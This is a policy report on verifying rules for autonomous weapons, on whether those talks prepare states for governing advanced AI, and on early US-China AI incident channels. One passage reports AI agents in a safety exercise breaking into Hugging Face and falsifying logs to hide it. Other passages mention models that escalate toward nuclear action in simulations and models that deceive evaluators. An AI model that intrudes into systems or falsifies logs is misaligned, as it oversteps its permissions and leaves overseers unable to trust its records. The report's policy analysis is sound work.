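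Random selection works well against a state that cheats often. If one recorded attack in 20 lacked human control and the organisation examined 60, it would have a 95% chance of drawing at least one illegal attack. If only one in 100 did, the chance would fall to 45%, and the organisation would need about 300 recordings to get back to 95%. An unregistered drone with no glass box would produce no code, so its attacks could never be selected.

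Weapons that destroy themselves when they strike are another difficulty. They would have to send their data to the control station before impact, and the station would compute both codes, so inspectors would lose the separate evidence from a box on the weapon. Altmann says the rules for this case still need working out. These rules matter a great deal because Ukraine and Russia have each fielded more than a million drones, by Kallenborn's account, and lose them in large numbers. Altmann also expects the equipment to cost very little compared with developing and maintaining the weapons, which is more plausible for a large military aircraft than for a converted hobby drone.

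Even a perfect record would not show whether every rule had been kept. The definition agreed in Geneva depends on what a weapon can do, whereas the recordings show only what an army did with it. States would have to add a duty to control each attack and define control. If software highlighted a truck and the pilot agreed within two seconds, the inspectors would see this on the video but could not call it a breach without a standard. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. The Geneva text is much looser. For a munition that searches for radars, the record of human decisions would end at launch, before the munition had found a target.

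Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Mittelsteadt quotes, considered verification effective if it caught any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. A recording that arrives months after an attack will often fail that test, though it may still deter commanders who fear exposure.

### Evidence that needs no cooperation

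Kallenborn looks for evidence that investigators could collect without the attacker's help. A drone that reacts faster than any human could is suspicious. So is a swarm of hundreds that adapts to events, since no team of pilots could plausibly direct it, although a large group following preprogrammed routes can look similar. Downed drones may contain flight logs and images, and one with no means of receiving commands was very probably operating autonomously. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, leaving investigators little to examine.

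This evidence would rarely settle a case, but the treaty organisation could use it to decide which recordings to request. It also helps with unregistered drones, whose wreckage might be the only sign that they existed.

### Inspecting and monitoring the weapon

Mittelsteadt, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, looked for ways to check a weapon before it attacks. He presented his ideas as starting points for engineers. The table shows their state in 2021, when he was writing.

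| Mechanism | What it detects | Access needed | Maturity in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification zones | A route by which AI could command the firing system | Code or wiring of the firing system and the parts that command it | Concept that would require redesigned weapons |
| Chip inspection | Processors made for AI | A look at the hardware, but no code | Simple in principle, suited to a first check |
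| Hash of approved code | Any change to the code since the inspection | The code itself, or a device that hashes it | Hashing well established, remote device theoretical |
| Obfuscated code | Changes, by comparing two scrambled copies | A scrambled copy that still runs | Weak, as the best methods took about a day to crack |
| Electromagnetic monitoring | Unfamiliar patterns while the software runs | A sensor attached to the weapon | Tested on malware, not on control of weapons |

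Verification zones are possible because a drone is made up of subsystems. Its owner would open the firing system to inspectors but could keep the operating system and fuel management closed. Inspectors would assume that every closed part contained AI, then trace where the firing system gets its orders. If an order to fire could come from a closed part, the drone would fail the inspection. A small program called a checkpoint could run between the closed parts and the firing system and block forbidden orders. It would be much easier for inspectors to read than the whole system.

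Mittelsteadt would let some checkpoints pass target coordinates from an AI system while blocking its orders to fire. A human would still decide whether to fire, but a machine could propose the target, so this would not satisfy anyone who wants people to choose the targets. Few existing weapons separate targeting from firing this clearly, and he expects states to introduce such designs gradually as they replace old equipment.

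Chip inspection is less intrusive but less conclusive. Kallenborn considers the absence of an AI chip strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous. Mittelsteadt is more cautious about small drones, because an ordinary processor may be enough to run their AI. An AI chip doesn't prove autonomy either, since it may only help a human pilot follow a target. The Geneva definition also covers the radar-hunting munition even if inspectors find no AI in it.

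Hashing and obfuscation are both *anti-tamper* techniques, which aim to make tampering slow, expensive or easy to detect. An inspector who approves a drone's code can store its hash and compare it with a new hash at the next visit. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device that would hash the code regularly and broadcast the result. A mismatch shows that something changed, but not what. An army at war may update its software every few weeks to overcome jamming, and each update would cause a mismatch until someone approved the new version. Obfuscation scrambles the code so that it still runs but people cannot easily understand it. Inspectors would hold a copy of the scrambled code, which could still reveal some of the weapon's functions and weaknesses, so hashing is safer for the owner.

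As electronics process instructions, they give off faint radio emissions known as Van Eck radiation. A sensor could learn the normal pattern of an approved drone and report anything unfamiliar without reading the code. Researchers funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, detected malware this way more than 99% of the time. This would be harder on a battlefield, because ageing chips, power lines and radar jammers all change the emissions. If one sensor in a hundred also gave a false alarm each day, a fleet of 10,000 drones would produce 100 false alarms a day. The method also depends on a sound first inspection, because an autonomous mode hidden in the approved software might never look unfamiliar to the sensor.

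### Rules that can be checked from outside

States could avoid most of these problems by limiting something visible. Lamberth and Scharre suggest in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a treaty could regulate size, weight or payload. Altmann and Suter would most prefer a ban on autonomous attack, then a ban on autonomous swarms, and both would need secure records. Their weaker options are limits on armed swarms, minimum sizes and caps on numbers. Inspectors could check these weaker limits mostly by visiting bases, observing exercises and comparing what they found with each state's declarations.

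A minimum size would keep armies from developing weapons that are especially easy to smuggle and hide. Altmann and Suter suggest two metres for armed drones and a diameter of 69 millimetres for missiles. Their 2021 database contained 24 types of armed drone under two metres, 19 of them deployed or on sale. Since then, Ukraine has received hundreds of small American attack drones, and soldiers on both sides have armed commercial quadcopters less than a metre across. The database had no armed drones under 20 centimetres, so a minimum of that size would be easier to accept but would restrict very little today.

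Caps on the number of weapons could be modeled on the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which limited tanks and aircraft. Counting works well for large equipment that stays in use for decades, but badly for drones that factories make by the hundred thousand and soldiers can assemble from civilian parts. Payload limits are also hard to check on small drones. Inspectors can see missile mounts on a large aircraft, but a hobby drone needs little alteration to drop a grenade.

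Inspectors checking a limit on deployment areas need to know only where a weapon is. States have kept certain weapons off the seabed and out of space, and the Outer Space Treaty lets parties visit one another's installations on the Moon. CNAS finds that bans of this kind succeeded only where the line was clear and the weapons had little military value there. A drone-free strip along a tense border would have a clear line, but drones would be most useful there and could cross the strip in minutes.

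None of these limits distinguishes a human pilot from a computer. A two-metre minimum would ban a small quadcopter under constant human control but allow a large aircraft that chose its own targets. Negotiators have accepted imperfect rules before because they could be checked. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Washington and Moscow could not agree in 1963 on inspections to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, so they left underground tests out of their treaty. This let them check compliance, but both continued testing underground for decades.

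### Whether an unverified rule is worth having

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 weapons treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight of any kind. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These figures describe the treaties' design and don't measure how well states kept them.

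The argument for rules without verification is that states have largely respected several of them. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and on blinding lasers. The laser ban does not prohibit states from acquiring or deploying the weapons, but Altmann and Suter report that no state did either and that even research on them ended. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions have no inspection body, but they require states to report on the stockpiles they destroy, and an independent group of campaigners monitors compliance.

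Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, draws the opposite lesson from the ban on expanding bullets. Colonial powers claimed that it applied only to wars between European nations, and weak enforcement let them act on that claim. She contrasts this ban with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have strong powers. Wan and colleagues fear that rules on autonomous weapons will follow the Biological Weapons Convention, under which reporting is voluntary and nobody verifies compliance. Altmann adds that, without checks, fear that others were cheating would tempt even honest states to keep forbidden weapons secretly.

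CNAS reconciles these cases by arguing that states don't need a formal inspection system if they can observe compliance by some other means. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification provision, but battleships under construction were hard to hide. Observation matters because states often restrain themselves for fear of retaliation. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the 1925 ban on poison gas would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas.

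A rule on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce than the rules in these examples. Gas and blinding lasers leave distinctive injuries, but a missile leaves the same wreckage whether a person or a computer chose the target, so a victim may not recognise a violation and retaliate for it. Armies also expect far more from autonomy than they did from expanding bullets. An unverified rule could still discourage open development, exports and training, particularly in countries where journalists and legislators can ask questions. It would be much less reassuring to a government that feared a secret software update to a rival's existing drones.

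Verification also affects whether a treaty can become law. The United States needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty after a debate in which verifiability was a major issue. Altmann notes that opponents of arms control have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext, so better technology would not win over all of them.

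States could test secure records before they agree on a treaty. Altmann suggests that they voluntarily give hash codes of their recordings to a trusted intermediary, which would confirm on request that a recording was authentic. An army accused of letting a drone choose its own targets could then release the video and show that nobody had edited it since the attack.

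## Judging whether practice on weapons prepares states for advanced AI

A rule on autonomous weapons could be worth having even if governments learned nothing from it about AI in general. In his 2020 essay for the Future of Life Institute, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Anthony Aguirre argued that they would learn a good deal. Six years later, much of his reasoning is still sound, but his assumption that these weapons are the easiest place to start looks doubtful.

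### The argument, premise by premise

Aguirre argues that autonomous weapons and artificial general intelligence (AGI) raise many of the same problems, including racing, military involvement, secrecy and unpredictable behaviour, and that states need years to build the skills and institutions for handling them. Aguirre also expects rival powers to find it easier to agree on autonomous weapons than on anything else in AI, because the weapons are unpopular and few interest groups defend them. Their agreement would then be a precedent for avoiding a wider race.

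Autonomous weapons and AGI pose similar governance problems in some respects but not others. Aguirre calls military involvement inevitable for weapons but only possible for AGI. One commenter on the essay saw at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science, engineering or commercial services, and doubted that treaties about warfare could deal with it. Aguirre agreed that work on weapons governance would then matter less and bodies such as the OECD would matter more. Companies have led the field since then, but the military has moved closer to them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships between defence contractors and prominent AI companies to put the most advanced models to military use.

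Armies also have a reason to want unpredictability that developers of civilian AI seldom share. Aguirre points out that in a fight between autonomous weapons, an army wants its machines to be predictable to its own officers but unpredictable to the enemy. The negotiators in Geneva cut the requirement for predictable operation from their draft, so their practice has so far produced no common rule on unpredictability, the problem closest to the worries about advanced AI.

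History gives some support to the premise that cooperation takes time. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre count more than 15 arms control meetings among the leading military powers between 1868 and 1938, and they stress how much patience even modest results required. They also give examples of agreements that led to later ones, going back to ancient prohibitions on poison, which helped bring about the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons. But in such examples the earlier effort had succeeded, so the examples are not evidence that diplomats learn much from years of talks without an agreement, like those in Geneva so far.

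Wan and colleagues suggest that practice may not be what states lack. In their account, states built the most durable inspection systems when undetected cheating could be disastrous for rivals who had no other way to discover it. Experienced officials could make better use of such a moment, but they could not create one.

Aguirre cites a vote by AI researchers and two opinion polls as evidence that lethal autonomous weapons are unpopular. Many AI researchers voted on the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines for AI, and the principle against an arms race in these weapons got the most support. One poll found that 73% of Europeans surveyed wanted a treaty prohibiting the weapons. For the other, he reports 61% in favour of using them and 22% against, but he has probably swapped the figures, because they would undermine his point. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned both polls,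 and Aguirre concedes that opinions change easily.

His claim about interest groups has held up less well. In 2020 he wrote that few if any manufacturers were profiting from the weapons a treaty might prohibit. Fujimoto and Benz now describe a growing coalition of arms makers and AI companies with a financial stake in military AI. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a weapon may be easier to ban before armies rely on it. That advantage is shrinking as the war in Ukraine continues.

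Readers of the essay feared that a weapons treaty would use up governments' and companies' goodwill towards global AI rules. Aguirre saw no reason to think goodwill was in fixed supply and expected each agreement to make others easier, although he allowed that goodwill might get used up, as political capital does in a legislature. The historical record supports his view if the treaty changes what armies do, but a treaty that only restated existing law would be a much weaker precedent.

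### How alike the two cases are

Governments order weapons, so a defence ministry that accepts a limit can write it into its contracts. Advanced AI comes mostly from private companies with civilian customers. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, list this among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which governments led in developing. A state that signed a limit on AI would have to impose it on its companies by law, and officials get little practice at that in the Geneva talks.

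Autonomous weapons and advanced AI both depend on software that outsiders cannot see. But training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and someone has to buy, house and power them, so the training is easier to notice than a change to a drone's software.

A weapons rule also needs many more parties than a rule on advanced AI, because dozens of countries own armed drones and far fewer can train the most capable models. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together controlled 90% of the world market for chipmaking equipment in 2023. Kissinger and Allison called China the only AI superpower apart from the United States. Two governments could therefore settle much about advanced AI between themselves, and negotiating among 128 is poorly suited to preparing them for that.

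Civilians would lose almost nothing if armies gave up autonomous weapons that target people, although the drones and image-recognition software used in them have many peaceful uses. But a limit on advanced AI could hold back medicine, research and business, and governments would have to justify that loss to voters and investors.

Autonomous weapons rules and advanced AI agreements differ most in what a violation looks like. A breach of a weapons rule could be a single attack that no person decided on. It may kill people, but it will seldom change the balance between states, and a treaty can survive a few such attacks. A breach of an AI agreement might be one hidden training run that harms nobody until the model is finished, by which time the cheater may have a lasting lead. Inspections that catch nine violations in ten might therefore be good enough for a weapons rule but useless for an AI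 agreement.

Lamberth and Scharre offer a more systematic way to compare the cases. In their view, states want arms control when a weapon's military value is low compared with its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and threats to stability. Success depends on whether the limit is clear, whether states can comply and verify that others do, and how many countries must take part. Compliance can fail by accident. In August 1940 German bombers flew off target and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides abandoned their restraint about bombing cities.

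Lamberth and Scharre do not score individual technologies, so the ratings below are this report's judgements and are open to dispute. The ratings for advanced AI assume a limit on the size of training runs.

| Criterion | Autonomous weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Poor, since armies expect autonomy to decide battles | Poor, and commercial value makes restraint costlier still |
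| Perceived horribleness | Good for weapons that target people, fair for others | Fair, since the feared catastrophe has no victims yet |
| Clear line | Fair, with an agreed definition but no agreed standard of control | Fair, since compute is measurable but dangerous abilities are harder to define |
| Ability to comply | Fair, since a machine may attack the wrong target | Good, since nobody starts a huge training run by accident |
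| Ability to verify | Poor, since a software update can change everything | Fair, since inspectors can count chips but not easily see their workload |
| Few countries needed | Poor | Good now, worse if training becomes cheaper |

Autonomous weapons do better on these ratings only for horribleness, so they are not an easy first case. The comparison would change for a different kind of AI rule. A ban on using AI for cyberattacks, for example, would probably be at least as hard to check as a ban on autonomous attacks. Practice on weapons seems most likely to help states clearly define a technology that consists largely of software, because negotiators face that difficulty in both cases.

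### Objections to starting with weapons

States have mostly renounced chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, although nuclear weapons are far more terrible. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often when a weapon is not especially valuable. If so, a first attempt at governing AI through limits on weapons that armies badly want could fail for reasons that have little to do with AI.

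In reply, Aguirre proposes starting with weapons that are easy to abuse and of little use to major powers, such as tiny drones that kill individuals, and leaving missile defences alone. Yet he estimates that such drones might cost $100 each. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the price, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. An army might well want a weapon that cheap. Aguirre argues that the great powers should fear it more than they want it, because it could cancel a lead that took them decades of spending to build. This is a good argument and resembles the reasoning behind nuclear non-proliferation, but it has not yet persuaded Russia or the United States to accept a binding rule.

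A conspicuous failure could also convince governments that limits on AI do not work. The history of cluster munitions is somewhat reassuring, because a process separate from the CCW, begun in 2007, led to a treaty that 111 states signed. Wan and colleagues attribute its success to four differences from the CCW: the states committed to a common goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups. They recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons.

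But this would be the wrong lesson for advanced AI. The United States, Russia and China did not sign the cluster munitions treaty, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons since. Wan and colleagues believe that the treaty still made such use more damaging to a state's reputation. An AI agreement without the United States and China would leave out the two states that matter most, and damage to their reputations would do little to make up for the lack of their consent.

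A third difficulty concerns the campaign that put these weapons on the agenda. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) compared how this campaign and those against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines described the weapon, whom they mobilised and where they sought a treaty. The landmine campaigners had photographs of victims, data from field hospitals, and studies suggesting that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. Opponents of blinding lasers could appeal to a fear that everyone understands. In both cases people could recognise the weapon and its typical injury.

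Autonomy has neither advantage, because it is a function that armies can add to almost any weapon. Rosert and Sauer found that the campaign had nevertheless copied its predecessors' main argument, that the weapon cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Their earlier paper, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, had already identified the argument's flaw. Once people believe a machine can make the distinction, the argument makes the machine acceptable. The name "killer robots" attracted attention but made the problem sound like science fiction.

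Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to argue instead that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines violates human dignity, to seek a duty of human control rather than a ban, and to press for majority voting in the CCW. The duty of control would be the most useful of these for advanced AI. The dignity argument concerns the act of killing, while fears about advanced AI are about losing control of it or falling behind a rival. A humanitarian campaign also gives generals and security advisers little practice in discussing stability, surprise and cheating, which are the subjects they would want to hear about.

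Their study also bears on whether practice helps. Veterans of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns helped to plan the new one, bringing skill in lobbying and building coalitions but also an argument and a type of treaty that fitted the new problem badly. Campaigners have since recognised that they need to adjust. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners, offers strategies for adapting humanitarian disarmament while preserving its principles.

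The president of the November conference said that the next two years would clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. That task has no obvious counterpart in an agreement about AI training runs. Anews reported that disputes over procedure kept the conference from reviewing how members carry out the existing convention, which disappointed the UN's disarmament chief. An AI agreement would need frequent review because the technology changes quickly.

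The best reply is that people can use what they learned in the weapons talks without adopting the same procedures. Rosert and Sauer thought that governments had learned a lot since 2014, partly from campaigners' briefings and reports. A diplomat who has spent years on the difference between what a system can do and what its maker intended would be useful in talks about AI models, whatever the voting rule.

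### Fourteen years of talks as evidence

After the conference, Future of Life Institute founder Max Tegmark complained that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year" (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). He was evidently counting from 2013, when the subject reached the United Nations.

Fourteen years is slow but not unheard of. Blinding lasers came up at a diplomatic conference in the 1970s, Sweden and Switzerland decided to pursue a ban in 1986, and states adopted one in 1995. Negotiations on the landmine treaty took only 14 months, but they followed earlier efforts that had produced weak rules. Someone defending Aguirre's argument could also cite growing support among states. Rosert and Sauer counted 30 states in favour of a ban in 2020 and thought a campaign needed about a third of all states, including influential ones, before others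 would follow. By March 2026, more than 70 states wanted negotiations, which is a large shift even though not all of them were asking for a ban.

Sceptics can point out that this support produced no mandate for a treaty, because the CCW still decides by consensus. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, told the conference that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Fujimoto and Benz make the same point about AI in general, arguing that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, while AI may have changed before negotiators finish.

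The record is therefore weak evidence that states can never agree on AI, but stronger evidence that they may not agree in time. The elements that the experts adopted in September 2026 also contain no inspection system, so more than a decade of talks has given states hardly any practice in verification, the skill that an agreement on advanced AI would need most.

### Other places to practise

The 2024 promise by the American and Chinese leaders to keep nuclear decisions in human hands was easy to make. It gives states little practice in verification because, as Lamberth and Scharre note, rivals probably could not observe what AI does inside a nuclear command system. The promise also doesn't cover AI systems that advise the people making the decisions. Fujimoto and Benz report that an American plan to connect military data and command systems includes nuclear command. They cite simulations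 in which five language models, playing national decision-makers, all tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are now old, but newer ones could still steer a president towards a bad decision, even if a human formally made it.

An agreement about incidents would govern behaviour that states can observe. Lamberth and Scharre propose one for uncrewed ships, modelled on the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It could set rules for how an autonomous vessel behaves near other ships and how an armed one signals that it is about to escalate. Each navy could write its own software, because the rules would cover only what the vessel does. A software update could change that behaviour overnight, but other navies might notice. A hotline for AI incidents, such as the channel that the United States and China announced in September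 2026, would also give states practice in explaining a malfunction to a rival before the rival retaliates.

Joint technical work on verification would most directly address the gap left by Geneva. Fujimoto and Benz recall that two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked identical from outside, but the treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Experts built a detector that told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz think that AI has no comparable test for spotting a harmful system before it does harm, and that AI researchers should help develop one. Engineers from rival states could begin this work before their governments agree on any limit. The risk is that each side learns how to defeat the other's methods. Even if the engineers develop a good instrument, governments would not be obliged to use it.

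Fujimoto and Benz doubt that it is time for AI arms control, and suggest that states begin with measures that build confidence through openness without setting limits. None of these efforts has to wait for a weapons treaty. If officials have time for only one more effort, joint work on verification would probably teach them the most.

### Signs that practice had helped

The experts in Geneva have until 2028 to produce their instrument. If the United States and China both accepted an instrument with even one restriction beyond existing law, that would be the first real sign that rival powers can limit a military use of AI together. A voluntary trial of secure attack records by two rival armies would be just as informative, because it would provide experience with verification, which is still missing.

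The effect on advanced AI would show up later, in negotiations over advanced AI. Observers could check whether delegations include people who worked on autonomous weapons, and whether they reuse the capability definition or the phrase "control and human judgment" in their drafts. Formal and informal expert meetings in Geneva took from 2014 to 2026 to settle a definition of autonomous weapons. If negotiators on advanced AI settled theirs in two years, that would suggest they had learned from the weapons talks.

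Such signs can mislead, since governments that cooperate on weapons may simply be more willing to cooperate on everything. It would be better evidence than a second agreement alone if AI negotiators reused people and wording from the weapons talks, provided that what they reused worked. If they adopted the Geneva definition and then spent years removing it, practice would have carried over and done harm. The clearest evidence against Aguirre's view would be governments citing the failure in Geneva as their reason for refusing to discuss AI.

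## Building agreement that advanced AI should be monitored internationally

No government has agreed to let outsiders monitor how its companies develop advanced AI. The United States and China have promised to tell each other about serious AI incidents, but they have not said publicly which incidents they mean. If governments ever agree to monitoring, they will probably do so after smaller agreements that give officials a reason, and some of the means, to go further. The table sets out one plausible series of these agreements.

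| Stage | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A shared account of the risks | International scientific reports, and overlapping official warnings in China and the West | An assessment that Washington and Beijing both endorse |
| National reporting duties | Binding rules in the European Union and some American states, and Chinese rules for public AI services | A federal duty in the United States, and Chinese rules that clearly cover unreleased models |
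| Exchange of incident reports | An American-Chinese agreement to set up a channel | Publicly known contacts and procedures |
| A common threshold for concern | Suggestions from outside experts | An official text |
| Consent to outside monitoring | Proposals from scientists and company heads | Consent from any government with leading developers |

States need not follow this order strictly. Washington and Beijing began working on the channel before either could count on its own companies to report to it. That is a weakness, because a government can pass on only the reports it receives.

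### A shared account of the risks

Governments will not fund monitoring for a danger they don't believe in. The broadest scientific attempt to find common ground is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers. The report found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may choose useless measures, while one that waits for proof may act too late. The report recommends no policies, which makes it easier for governments to accept but leaves them to decide whether anyone should monitor developers.

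In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews research, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments exchange views. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can require a state to report anything or admit an inspector. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour. Paraguay and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted against.

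Scientists have gone further in unofficial meetings. Chinese and Western researchers have drafted joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September they asked governments to agree on registering models, reporting incidents and setting warning signs that would trigger emergency plans. These proposals covered much of the sequence in the table two years before the American and Chinese governments took up incident reports. The statements did not commit any government, but they showed that experts on both sides could agree on wording.

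Official Chinese documents now list many of the same dangers. In an interview with The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao cited the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from China's technical committee on cybersecurity standards. The framework covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments.

The governments are further apart on how serious these dangers are and what to do about them. During his September visit to Washington, Xi Jinping spoke of keeping AI under human control. Donald Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in November, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, although he added that it needed watching. (SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.)

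### How escaped agents changed the debate

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents ran on OpenAI models and were taking part in a safety exercise. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that they also falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

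These events gave diplomats a case to discuss. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He found it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A government facing such an intrusion would need that assurance within hours, and neither a scientific panel nor a yearly conference could provide it.

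Company heads also changed the debate. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Eleven days later both men asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Altman said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. This weakened the industry's usual argument that no company can risk slowing down.

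Beijing responded critically to the appeal. Amodei's essay had also called for blocking chip sales to China, preventing the theft of model weights and restricting unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs). When Reuters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the calls to slow down, its spokesman complained of "threat narratives" and vicious competition. Zhao thinks the spokesman was responding to the framing, and that Beijing's view of any particular slowdown remains open. He expects China to judge such proposals by their effect on competition as well as on safety. Amodei's essay invites that judgment because it proposes slowing AI while preserving America's lead.

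Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, drew a different lesson from the same incident. He told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team's requests for help defending itself. The team used an open Chinese model instead. He considers control of AI by a few companies and countries a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. But in November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a vastly smarter superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development.

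### National rules that could feed an international system

The European Union has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. Under its AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. A thousand H100 chips would need about 116 days at full rated speed to do that much computation. Developers of such models must notify the Commission, test the models and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

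The Act also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement, so European officials could start sharing some incident reports without a new treaty. But the Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and these are the uses that rival governments are likely to be most suspicious of.

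China's binding rules mostly apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Zhao explains that regulators can inspect such a company's training data and algorithms and require some security assessments before launch. No rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory. Publishing a model's weights may not by itself count as providing a service, and the rules may not cover an agent that escapes during an internal test either. The Chinese framework that covers such escapes is nonbinding guidance.

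In the United States, states have acted before the federal government. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its loss-of-control category covers only cases that cause death or bodily injury. Another category covers some models that deceive their developers, but a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could still fall outside the law. Illinois has an audit law, which adds a check on companies' claims about themselves. Since American states cannot make treaties, a federal office would have to collect these reports before anyone could pass them to Beijing.

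The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory plan built on internal controls and independent audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted at a meeting on 3 December. By the end of December, they are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by the end of January 2027, and a board committee should meet by then to review compliance.

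None of these deadlines requires a company to report an incident to the government. The quality of the audits is also uncertain. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, because careless audit firms could otherwise undercut careful ones. He has a commercial interest in such rules, but his worry is reasonable when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

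Embedded evaluators would learn more than an auditor who visits once a year. Under Amodei's proposal, an outside evaluator would have the same access as an employee while a model was in training, and could test whether the model had crossed an agreed danger threshold. The evaluator could also confirm the facts in an incident report before a government sent it abroad. A foreign government would still want to know who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them, and whether they may speak to anyone outside the company.

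### The American-Chinese incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden. Trump and Xi took the subject up again in 2026. In July, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026), a Chinese spokesman said Beijing was willing to carry out an "important consensus" on AI that the two leaders had reached, but he gave no details.

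The practical work began in New York in September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first AI dialogue, though it was the first only in the new round.

Trump and Xi endorsed the idea at their Washington summit later that week. The White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, which would meet by November. China's foreign ministry described both in similar terms but kept calling the technology AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the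 other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

The November round took place in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists Bessent's aims for it as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a direct channel for serious incidents. Outside experts hoped for less, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country saw the risks and what it could do about them at home.

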